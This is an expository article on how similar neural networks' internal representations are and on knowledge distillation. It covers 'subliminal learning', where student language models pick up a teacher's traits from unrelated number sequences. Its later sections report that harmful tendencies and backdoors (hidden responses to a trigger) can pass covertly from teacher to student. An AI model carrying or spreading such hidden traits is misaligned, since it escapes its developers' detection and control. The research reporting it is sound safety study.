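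*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports that ordinary stitching does fail in this way, and that the combined network can also exploit cues that neither original network had learned to use. It proposes a stricter form of stitching that distinguishes models that rely on different cues. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a network with random weights as a control. If that also works well, the connecting layer has done much of the learning itself.

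Stitching also depends on direction. The input to a layer can always stand in for the layer's output, because the layer itself makes the conversion. The reverse may be impossible if the layer discards information. Almudévar and Ortega therefore stitch both ways and keep the lower score. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision networks and found that stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other.

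### One function with many representations

*Not all solutions are created equal*, by Braun, Grant and Saxe, works out exactly how much hidden representations can vary without changing the outputs in two-layer linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix and the result by another. For example, suppose a network should map two numbers, a and b, to 4a and 4b. One solution has hidden activations 2a and 2b, then doubles both. Another has hidden activations 4a and b, then leaves the first unchanged and multiplies the second by 4. The outputs are identical for all inputs, but if a and b are independent and have equal variance, the CKA between the two hidden layers is only 0.75.

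Larger networks can produce the same outputs from a very wide range of hidden representations. For a task about items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose an optimal solution in which the items' hidden activations formed the outline of an elephant. Conversely, two networks can have the same hidden layer, and so a CKA of 1, but compute different functions because their last layers differ.

Braun and colleagues then asked what could force networks with the same function to have similar representations. Requiring good performance on further data or noisy inputs cannot, because that performance depends only on the function. In the example, adding noise to a and b causes the same error in both solutions, because both multiply the noise by 4.

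The two solutions differ in how robust they are to noise in the weights. For small noise, the expected squared error grows with the sum of the squared weights, which is 2² + 2² + 2² + 2² = 16 for the first solution and 4² + 1² + 1² + 4² = 34 for the second, so the first is about twice as robust. Braun and colleagues proved that, in general, the solutions most robust to noise in the weights all have the same pattern of similarities between training inputs, which is determined by the task's data. Any two of these solutions would therefore have a CKA of 1 on those inputs.

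Their experiments with ReLU networks support the same conclusion. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits, then changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training pictures together resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training picture to the same class. That agreement covers only the training set, but they also altered the pattern of similarities without changing the output for any input, for example by adding units whose outgoing weights are 0. Networks enlarged in this way generally lost accuracy faster when noise affected the weights.

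Training methods that keep weights small, such as weight decay, favor the robust solutions. This may partly explain why separately trained networks often have similar representations. A high similarity score could therefore reflect how the networks were trained more than what they compute. When Braun and colleagues predicted one linear network's hidden activations from another's by regression, the fit depended more on each network's type of solution than on whether the two computed the same function.

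### Nearly identical outputs

For many classifiers and language models, exactly equal outputs do tie the final representations together. These models compute the probability of a label y for an input x from a vector f(x) for the input and a vector g(y) for the label:

P(y given x) is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y))

If two such models assign the same probability to every label for every input, and their vectors span the whole space, then one model's f is an invertible linear transformation of the other's. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that when the probabilities are only nearly the same, one model's f can be far from any such transformation of the other's.

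Imagine the label vectors as spokes of a wheel. In one model the spoke for "truck" lies between "automobile" and "ship", and in the other it lies between "automobile" and "horse". In both models, pictures of trucks point most nearly along the truck spoke. Lengthening all the spokes pushes the probability of "truck" towards 1 in both models, so their outputs become almost identical, while the representations stay as different as before. Nielsen and colleagues measured this in a pair of constructed models:

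| Length of label vectors | KL divergence between outputs | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.037 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Canonical correlation is 1 when the representations are linear transformations of each other, and near 0 when they have no linear relation.

KL divergence misses the difference because it gives little weight to unlikely labels. If one model gives "horse" a chance of one in a million and the other one in a billion, the divergence hardly changes, but the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by 6.9. Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined a log-likelihood variance distance, which measures how much the differences in log-probability vary across inputs and labels. If this distance is at most ε and the representations have M dimensions, then, under some further conditions on the models:

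dissimilarity of representations ≤ 2Mε

Dissimilarity here runs from 0 to 1, so the guarantee is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. Nielsen and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations that were 1.55 apart, far too much for the guarantee to apply. These networks did place trucks differently, as in the wheel example. They had similar test loss, but their outputs were not nearly identical, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1.

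On a small artificial task, wider networks had more similar representations, and their outputs were closer to each other under the new distance. This fits the claim that representations converge with scale, although the widest layers had only 256 units.

### What another network could use

Almudévar and Ortega explain the relation between representations and outputs in terms of usable information, which depends on who is trying to use it. First choose a family of predictors, such as all linear ones. Then:

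usable information = lowest loss without the representation − lowest loss with it

A representation that stores the two input bits of XOR determines the output. But if all four input pairs are equally likely, the best linear predictor does no better than guessing, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits. A small ReLU network can extract the full 1 bit.

On this account, two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither has usable information about the answer that the other lacks. They are representationally similar if neither has usable information about the input that the other lacks. Representational similarity implies functional similarity for every task whose answer depends only on the input, provided the allowed predictors can be chained. The reverse is not true, because two networks can both keep all the information a task requires but discard different information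 about the input.

The experiments agreed with the theory. When representational similarity was close to its maximum, stitching almost always preserved more than 95% of the accuracy. Many pairs with low similarity also stitched well. Layers that were interchangeable for sorting pictures into 100 classes were almost always at least as interchangeable for the coarser task of sorting them into the 20 groups that contain those classes. All the comparisons were between networks of the same broad type, and none involved transformers.

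This theorem does not contradict the results of Braun and colleagues, because it concerns what the best possible late layers could compute from a representation, so two networks with the same hidden layer and opposite answers would count as functionally similar.

### How well the scores track outputs in practice

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built *ReSi*, a benchmark that tests 24 similarity measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. For two of its six tests, they took ten networks that differed only in their random seeds and computed the similarity of the last hidden layers for each of the 45 pairs. In one test, they checked whether pairs with more similar layers also had closer accuracy. In the other, they checked whether those pairs had closer outputs.

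In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandaita and Gerken (2026) repeated these tests with new measures that combine several layers. Each layer defines a random walk that tends to step between inputs the layer represents similarly. Taking one step for each layer in turn gives more weight to similarities that the layers share. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 would mean that the measure ordered the pairs perfectly. BERT and SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, classified sentences from film reviews as positive or not. ResNet18 and VGG19 classified photographs.

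| Measure | Outputs, BERT | Outputs, SmolLM2 | Accuracy, BERT | Accuracy, SmolLM2 | Accuracy, ResNet18 | Accuracy, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.36 | −0.20 |
| Procrustes | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.14 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Shared nearest neighbors | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.31 | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| CKA over several layers | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
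| Distance correlation over several layers | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

No measure of representational similarity performs best in every setting. Across all six tests, Klabunde and colleagues ranked CKA first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. For ResNet18 networks, the 24 measures' correlations with the output comparisons ranged from −0.41 to 0.45. Khandaita and Gerken report that their own measures also had mixed results on graphs.

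Small correlations in these tests mean little, because the 45 pairs come from only ten networks. The high figures for the new measures also need some caution. For the language models, the best layers to combine were spread through the network when the target was accuracy but were the deepest layers when the target was outputs, so someone with a new set of networks would not know in advance which layers to use for another purpose.

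The evidence is weaker still for unfamiliar inputs. Khandaita and Gerken used an older benchmark of BERT models with different pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. The established similarity measures had rank correlations with differences in stress-test accuracy of at most 0.24 on sentences with antonyms and 0.12 on sentences with numbers. CKA over several layers reached 0.41 and 0.20. The benchmark doesn't measure whether models agree on individual sentences.

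### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw pictures. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the center, and returns a color. The picture shows the network's output for every pixel, so two networks that draw the same picture are equivalent on those inputs, within a small tolerance.

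One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Over many generations, its users bred a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the network that draws the skull into ordinary layers, then trained a second network with the same layers, from random weights, to draw the same skull.

The activations of any hidden unit also form a picture. In the bred network, these pictures are mostly symmetrical from an early layer on, and some units correspond to features such as the eyes or the mouth. In the trained network, they are irregular patchworks, and the left and right halves match only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be one concept, and entangled because parts that should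 be independent interfere. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce such representations, perhaps in large language models too.

Changing a weight makes the difference visible in the output. Varying one weight in the bred network might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while varying one in the trained network distorts the picture with no recognizable pattern. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such representations as equivalent under observation but different under intervention.

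Whether this matters for later learning is easiest to judge from a smaller case. These two networks agree for every number x when all their weights are 2:

y = w · |x|

y = u · max(0, x) + v · max(0, −x)

Suppose both networks are now trained on one new example, in which x = 3 should give 9. The first network changes w to 3 and returns 9 for x = −3 as well. The second changes only u, because v has no effect at x = 3, and still returns 6 for x = −3. Two networks can therefore agree on their entire domain and then learn different functions from the same new data. A defender of the extensional view could reply that a network and its training method together define a function from new examples to new outputs, and that this function differs between the two networks.

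Which network learns better depends on the new task. The first network needs examples from only one side if the new function is symmetrical, but the second has the advantage if only the right side should change. Kumar and colleagues expect unified representations to help because they think new tasks usually preserve old regularities. They changed single weights, and the results make this plausible, but they did not measure how fast either skull network learns another picture.

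In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how organization affects learning. While training one network, they trained a second to compress and reconstruct the first's hidden activations, and penalized the first when reconstruction was poor. This encourages regular activations, since irregular ones are harder to compress. On division modulo 97, a transformer normally fits its training examples long before it can solve held-out problems. With the penalty and weight decay, the median run reached 99% accuracy on held-out problems in about a twelfth as many steps as with weight decay alone.

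This is good evidence that encouraging regular activations can speed up learning. It does not settle the question about the skulls, because the transformers with and without the penalty did not start from the same finished function, and the experiment measured learning of the original task rather than a later one.

Kumar and colleagues consider the objection that the trained skull network might look orderly after a rotation of its hidden activations, a change that CKA ignores. They tried an alternative set of axes and varied the weights in random directions, and still found disorder. They concede that more data might unify a fractured representation, and report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 could do both. They suspect that fractures remain wherever data are scarce. But GPT-3's mistake was a difference in outputs, so it is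 weak evidence about networks whose outputs agree everywhere.

They also accept that other architectures and training methods might behave differently. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), a possible counterexample, describes representations in which independent parts of a situation occupy separate directions. Three independent parts with three possible states each would then need only 3 × (3 − 1) = 6 dimensions, compared with 3³ = 27 for a representation of every combination. Another weakness of the skull comparison is that the trained network had only a single picture to reproduce, so nothing in that task rewarded it for treating skulls as symmetrical.

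### What a score would need to show about new inputs

Suppose the last hidden layers of networks f and g produce the activations h(x) and k(x), which the weights W and V turn into scores. For any linear map M from k to h, and leaving out biases:

f(x) − g(x) = W · [h(x) − M · k(x)] + (W · M − V) · k(x)

The first term comes from differences between the representations that the map cannot remove. The second comes from differences in how the last layers use what the representations share. CKA and Procrustes distance contain no information about the second term, so the final weights must be checked even when the score is perfect. For the outputs to agree within a tolerance, the sum of the two terms must also be small on every input in the domain, whereas similarity scores summarize a whole sample.

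A similarity score would be most useful if researchers could compute it on familiar inputs and infer whether two networks agree on new ones, since if they had the new inputs they could count disagreements directly. The quus network and the ordinary adder show that no such score can guarantee agreement on new inputs. When both numbers are below 57, the two networks have identical hidden activations, so CKA on those pairs is exactly 1, but their outputs differ on all other pairs.

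The score is more informative on inputs where the rules the networks are likely to have learned conflict. Klabunde and colleagues used such inputs in another of the ReSi tests. They added artificial shortcuts to the training data that revealed the right label to varying degrees, then compared representations on test data with random shortcuts. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, CKA scored 1.00 at distinguishing ResNet18 networks trained with different shortcuts. With BERT, CKA scored 0.38 and the best measures scored 0.64.

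For inputs that nobody can construct in advance, the evidence would have to come from how well similarity scores predict disagreement on other inputs. Researchers would score how similar the internal representations of many pairs of networks are on familiar inputs, and record how often each pair's outputs disagree on several new kinds of input. They would then test whether the relation between score and disagreement holds for further kinds of input and for networks with other training settings. The score would also have to predict disagreement on new inputs better than the pair's disagreement rate on familiar inputs does, because that rate can be measured from outputs alone.

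## What a student network copies from its teacher

Two networks with similar activations on familiar inputs can still produce different outputs on new ones. Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, on a chosen set of inputs. Developers mostly use it to make a small network that takes little compute to run and performs nearly as well as a large one. They can also use it to test how far agreement extends, by measuring how well the two networks match on inputs outside the chosen set. Students often match their teachers less closely than one would expect, even on the inputs used for training. Yet some students acquire a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits.

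### The training objective

Suppose a teacher gives a picture the scores 5 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". Distillation divides the scores by a number τ, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

p(class) is proportional to exp(score / τ)

| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 57% | 27% | 16% |

A higher temperature gives more weight to what the teacher's scores reveal about the less likely classes, such as that this cat looks more like a dog than a truck. The student then minimizes:

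loss = α · (error on the true labels) + (1 − α) · τ² · cross-entropy(teacher, student)

The cross-entropy is −Σ p(teacher) · log p(student), summed over the classes. It is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If α is 0, the student learns from the teacher without receiving the true labels.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) set α to 0 in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* to study fidelity (how closely a student's outputs match its teacher's) separately from accuracy. They measured how often the two networks gave the same top answer on test inputs, and the KL divergence between their probabilities.

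Accurate networks agree on many inputs even if nobody trained one to imitate another, so a test of whether a student copies its teacher needs a control. Stanton and colleagues distilled more students from an independently trained teacher and checked how often those students agreed with the first teacher.

### Students that do not match

Distillation worked as intended on an easy task. The teacher was a small network that was trained on only 200 handwritten digits and reached about 85% accuracy. A student of the same design, trained on hundreds of thousands of pictures that the teacher had labeled, agreed with it on over 99% of test pictures. The student must have copied most of the teacher's mistakes.

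The result was different on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The teacher and student were both ResNet-56s, a much deeper design. Even after the researchers added 50,000 artificial pictures to the transfer data, the student and teacher agreed on less than 80% of test pictures. When the teacher was an average of five networks, the best of many ways of altering the training pictures raised agreement to 86%. Students of an unrelated teacher often agreed with this teacher nearly as well as its own students did, which means that much of the agreement came from accuracy rather than imitation.

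When a student has the same architecture as its teacher, a lack of capacity cannot explain the gap between them, because the student would match the teacher exactly if it had the same weights. The transfer data might not determine the teacher's function, just as the training strings for brackets do not determine a single rule. Training might also fail to find a student that matches the teacher even on the transfer data.

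Stanton and colleagues concluded that the second problem was the main one. The student matched the teacher on only 95% of the transfer data with the 50,000 artificial pictures, and on 60% with the heaviest alterations to the pictures. A smaller network, ResNet-20, reached 79% agreement after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000.

When the student started from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights, training ended in a poor solution if the teacher's weights made up a quarter of the mixture or less. At 37.5%, the student reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher on the transfer data. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights made almost no difference, since test agreement was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from random weights.

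Improving the transfer data can make the optimization harder. The heaviest alterations gave the lowest agreement between student and teacher on the transfer data, but better test agreement than some milder ones. More varied inputs determine the teacher's function more fully, but they also give the student more to match.

### When closer imitation lowers accuracy

The ResNet-56 student was more accurate than its teacher when the transfer set was small, and it lost that advantage as its agreement with the teacher rose. This is less odd than it sounds, since a perfect copy cannot outperform the original. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyzes the gap between imitation and performance with an identity. If t₀ is the right output, t the teacher's and s the student's, it amounts to this for average squared errors:

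average of (s − t₀)² = average of (s − t)² + average of (t − t₀)² + 2 · average of (s − t)(t − t₀)

If the student copies the teacher exactly, s equals t and only the teacher's error remains. The last term is negative if the student's outputs tend to differ from the teacher's in the direction of the correct output. For example, if the correct output is 1, the teacher gives 0.6 and the student gives 0.8, then the student copies the teacher imperfectly but has a quarter of the teacher's squared error.

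A student gains more from imitating its teacher when the teacher is much better than the student would be if trained alone. When the teacher was an average of three networks, the student's accuracy rose slightly as its agreement with the teacher rose. Even with such teachers, the student with the highest fidelity was not always the most accurate.

### Fidelity in 2025 and 2026

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained students on varying fractions of the teacher's data. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, distillation raised accuracy to 61%, from 35% with ordinary training. With the full dataset, it added only two points. Across these conditions, the students whose agreement with the teacher rose most also gained the most accuracy, although agreement never reached 100%. The researchers concluded that most of the benefit accompanies closer imitation,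 but that perfect imitation is unnecessary.

Other studies found less benefit from imitating the teacher. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that a student language model's agreement with its teacher was only weakly related to the student's performance, and that the relation was negative on two sets of arithmetic problems. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), distillation made students somewhat more like their teachers, but the most accurate students imitated a random control teacher. A possible explanation for the mixed results is that copying helps mainly when the teacher provides information missing from the student's own data, as when those data are scarce.

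Agreement on the transfer data also carries over only partly to other tasks. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. The students were models that answer questions about charts, and their KL divergence from the teacher fell from 0.40–0.45 per token to 0.17–0.18 in about 100 training steps. On two other chart benchmarks, training on 300 questions closed only 18% and 32% of the accuracy gap between student and teacher, about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did.

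A student's accuracy also may not show what it failed to copy from its teacher. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) points out that distillation can change a model's social biases in ways that standard performance scores do not reveal.

### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2026, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the method Cloud and colleagues used.

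Researchers give a language model, the teacher, a particular trait, such as a love of owls, through fine-tuning or a system prompt (an instruction the model receives before the user's question). They ask the teacher to produce unrelated material, such as continuations of lists of numbers, and discard anything that refers to the trait. They fine-tune a student on what remains, then ask it neutral questions, such as what its favorite animal is. A control student trains on numbers from a model without the trait. In the founding study, the student named the teacher's animal more often than the control did. The study also reported the effect when the training data was code or written reasoning, and when the trait was a harmful tendency.

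The reproduction confirmed the general result for animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and then extended the test to actors and politicians. Qwen named Donald Trump as its favorite politician in about 0.06% of answers after training on ordinary numbers, and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Trump. A simple classifier barely separated a trait-bearing teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where guessing scores 0.5.

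The effect was weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. It was uneven even in Qwen, where students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the controls did. Training on numbers from teachers with an animal preference also cut the share of valid answers from about 99% to about 50%, so it disrupted the model as well as changing its preference.

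### Why matching any output can bring a student closer

A short argument explains how unrelated data could carry a trait. Let the student start from weights θ, and let the teacher's weights be θ + d, where d is the small change that gave it the trait. For a given input, let J be the table of rates at which each output changes with each weight. To a first approximation:

teacher's outputs − student's outputs = J · d

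The student minimizes half the squared length of this difference. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes its weights by:

step = η · Jᵀ · J · d

The product of the step and d is positive if the step points towards the teacher's weights and negative if it points away:

d · step = η · ‖J · d‖² ≥ 0

Because a squared length can't be negative, a small enough step towards the teacher's outputs cannot move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the input. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical account of this kind, based on shared starting weights.

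The same reasoning applies to the trait itself if the teacher acquired it by one small gradient step on a loss that rewards it. Then d points in the direction of steepest descent for that loss, so the student's step can't raise the loss either.

Suppose a model has two weights, p and q. Its score for "owl" is 2p + q, and its score for a certain number is p + q. Fine-tuning raises the teacher's p by 0.2 and its q by 0.1. The student then takes a gradient step that makes its number score match the teacher's new one.

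| Network | Change in p, q | Change in number score | Change in owl score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Student from the same start | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Student whose number score is p − 3q | 0.03, −0.09 | 0.3 | −0.03 |

The first student acquires 90% of the teacher's preference for owls just by matching the teacher's number score. The second student represents a model with different starting weights, in which the same weights affect the number score differently. It matches the teacher's number score equally well, but its preference for owls falls slightly.

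The argument rules out movement away from the teacher but does not guarantee movement towards it. If J · d is 0, the student learns nothing. For example, the two weights that produce the quus network's exception have no effect when both numbers are below 57, so an adder trained to match the quus network on those numbers would remain an adder.

A teacher network's preference for owls is easier to pass on to a student because it slightly changes many outputs unrelated to owls. Exceptions in real networks may also slightly change many unrelated outputs. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger, can pass from teacher to student through such changes.

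### From one small step to a whole training run

How well a student copies its teacher seems to depend on how close its starting weights are to the teacher's final weights, as in the experiment that mixed those final weights with random ones. The first-order argument did not apply to the students that gained nothing from starting at their teacher's initial weights, because those teachers had trained from scratch and their final weights were too far from the shared start for the approximation to hold. In experiments on subliminal learning, the shared start is an already trained language model, and the teacher differs from it only by a brief fine-tuning or a prompt.

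A teacher that gets its trait from a prompt has exactly the student's weights, so the weight difference d is 0 and the argument does not apply directly. But Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's activations. Adding the same vector at every position has the same effect as changing a bias, so the argument still applies approximately.

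Their experiments support this account. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated numbers, almost no preference passed to the student. Training shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as the teacher's, and undoing that shift removed over half of the acquired preference. Across 16 animals, the preference the vector alone could induce correlated at 0.75 with the preference students acquired. The vector evidently accounts for much of the effect, but not all.

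Each training example contributes very little. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, scored each number sequence by how much more likely it was under the trait prompt than under neutral ones. They also measured how far one training step on that sequence moved the student in the direction of the trait. The correlation between score and movement was only 0.05 to 0.27. When they sorted the sequences into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. Part of that increase comes from averaging over many sequences, but the small effects do accumulate.

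The guarantee also depends on the optimizer. Most developers train language models with Adam, which rescales the update to each weight separately. The product of d and the step is then no longer a square, so the guarantee fails. Yet Blank and colleagues found that preferences transferred with Adam and not with plain gradient descent, because a few weights with very large gradients dominated plain gradient descent's steps. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with plain gradient descent after raising the learning rate substantially. The one-step argument explains why transfer is possible, but we can't use it to predict which training recipe will produce it.

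### Adapters and prompts

Most of these experiments fine-tune students with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each of the model's weight matrices W and trains a small addition to it:

new W = W + scale · B · A

B has only r columns and A only r rows, so the change can have at most r independent directions. r is called the rank.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transmission rises with LoRA rank and then falls. It disappeared under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment, they trained Qwen, with its default system prompt, on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves. Before training, 8.9% of Qwen's answers mentioned wolves.

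| System prompt in the test | Rank 4 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 9.1% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Empty | 12.0% | 12.9% | 10.7% |

For cats and eagles, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt restored most of the effect. The student had acquired the preference only in contexts that resembled its training. A tester who left out the system prompt would have found almost no preference, even though the student's numbers and its favorite animal have no obvious connection to that prompt.

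Blank and colleagues also found no transmission under full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with 7 or 8 billion weights. But Tang and colleagues did find it under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, so adapters are not necessary, and "artifact" is too strong a word for the phenomenon as a whole. Pythia-160M is less than a fortieth the size of the other models, so this result doesn't show how common the effect is at larger scale. The lack of transmission in the larger models might also depend on the training settings the researchers tried.

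### Transfer between different models

Number sequences transfer a preference much less well between models that do not share weights. Liu and colleagues had Qwen, Llama and Gemma models each write 40,000 sequences as owl-lovers. They trained students on the 10,000 sequences most closely linked to the trait, as measured by the student's probabilities. Students of the same model as the teacher named owls in 6.8% to 29.3% of answers. In the six pairings of different models, students named owls in 0.8% to 2.1% of answers, compared with about 1% for untrained Qwen and Llama models.

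More training data can reveal a small transfer of preferences between different model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on a million sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats. A Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

Skills show the same contrast. In *Beyond Owls*, a Qwen model trained to count letters wrote answers to general instructions, and another copy of Qwen got better at counting letters after training on those answers. A Nemotron model trained on a Qwen teacher's answers did not improve. It could learn the skill, since training it directly on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

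Two copies of a model normally share the weights they had before pretraining and the order of their pretraining data. Tang and colleagues separated these factors by using versions of Pythia-160M that differed in initial weights, data order, or both. They trained each teacher to prefer an animal, then trained each student on numbers its teacher generated. The table shows how many students had a stronger preference for the animal than every control student, and the median gain among those students.

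| Shared by teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect exceeds chance in all four rows, so shared weights are not strictly necessary. They do make the effect much larger, and most of that benefit requires sharing the whole pretrained model. The medians leave out unsuccessful runs, so they overstate the effect in the last three rows. Still, some students with neither in common gained a great deal, up to 61 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text, so these figures may not carry over to practical distillation.

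Sharing a model mattered much less under on-policy distillation. Here the students wrote continuations of ordinary text, and the researchers screened out any that mentioned the animal. The teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs that differed in size and family. In 13 of the 30, the teacher from another model passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own model.

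This result is easier to explain than transfer through numbers. The filtered text is unrelated to the trait, but the teacher's outputs, which the student must match, include a probability for "bear" at every position. The student can therefore learn the preference directly, even from text that never mentions bears. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss. Transfer within one model fell sharply but did not vanish, and almost none remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

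### What sets agreement outside the transfer data

Starting from weights close to the teacher's matters most when the transfer data are narrow. If the data are numbers and the student receives only the numbers themselves, many changes to its weights would fit them. A student that starts very close to the teacher tends to change in much the same way the teacher did, but a student that starts from a different model can fit the numbers equally well without changing its favorite animal.

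Broader data reduce that freedom. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, trained students on between 1,000 and 40,000 examples from teachers that each loved one of 16 animals. The student's preference shifted most toward the teacher's animal in only two of the 16 cases with the smallest sets, but in 14 with the largest. With little data, the student of a tiger-loving teacher might come to favor lions. When the researchers fixed the total amount of training at 60,000 examples and varied how many were unique, more unique examples still made the trait clearer, so repetition can't explain the result. In the main experiments, the students started from the same model as their teachers, so the extra examples helped to specify a change that the shared weights had already made likely.

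A student can copy a teacher's behavior without sharing its weights if the training data display that behavior. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned specialist models on chemistry, physics and multilingual tasks, then trained students on the specialists' written reasoning. Across 27 evaluations of nine pairs, the specialists' strengths and weaknesses had a rank correlation of 0.957 with their students'. This also held when teacher and student came from different model families. Similar scores do not establish that the models gave the same answers, but the result differs greatly from the one for number sequences.

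The training method determines how much of the teacher's output the student receives and whether the student can match it. Full probabilities contain more information than sampled words, which may be why on-policy distillation passed on preferences in fewer steps. But a student can acquire its teacher's preference for an animal and still answer a large share of other questions differently. This is because many small changes can strengthen a single preference, while fidelity requires the student to match the teacher on each input.

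If a developer knows which new inputs matter, the simplest remedy is to add them to the transfer data. The teacher can label any input, so nobody has to supply correct answers. Adding arbitrary inputs does not work. When Stanton and colleagues added random noise or unrelated pictures, the student's accuracy and its agreement with the teacher both got worse on ordinary test pictures. If the important inputs are unknown, the better-supported choice is to start the student close to the teacher's final weights. This requires the student to have the teacher's architecture, which is usually not possible when the student is meant to be smaller.
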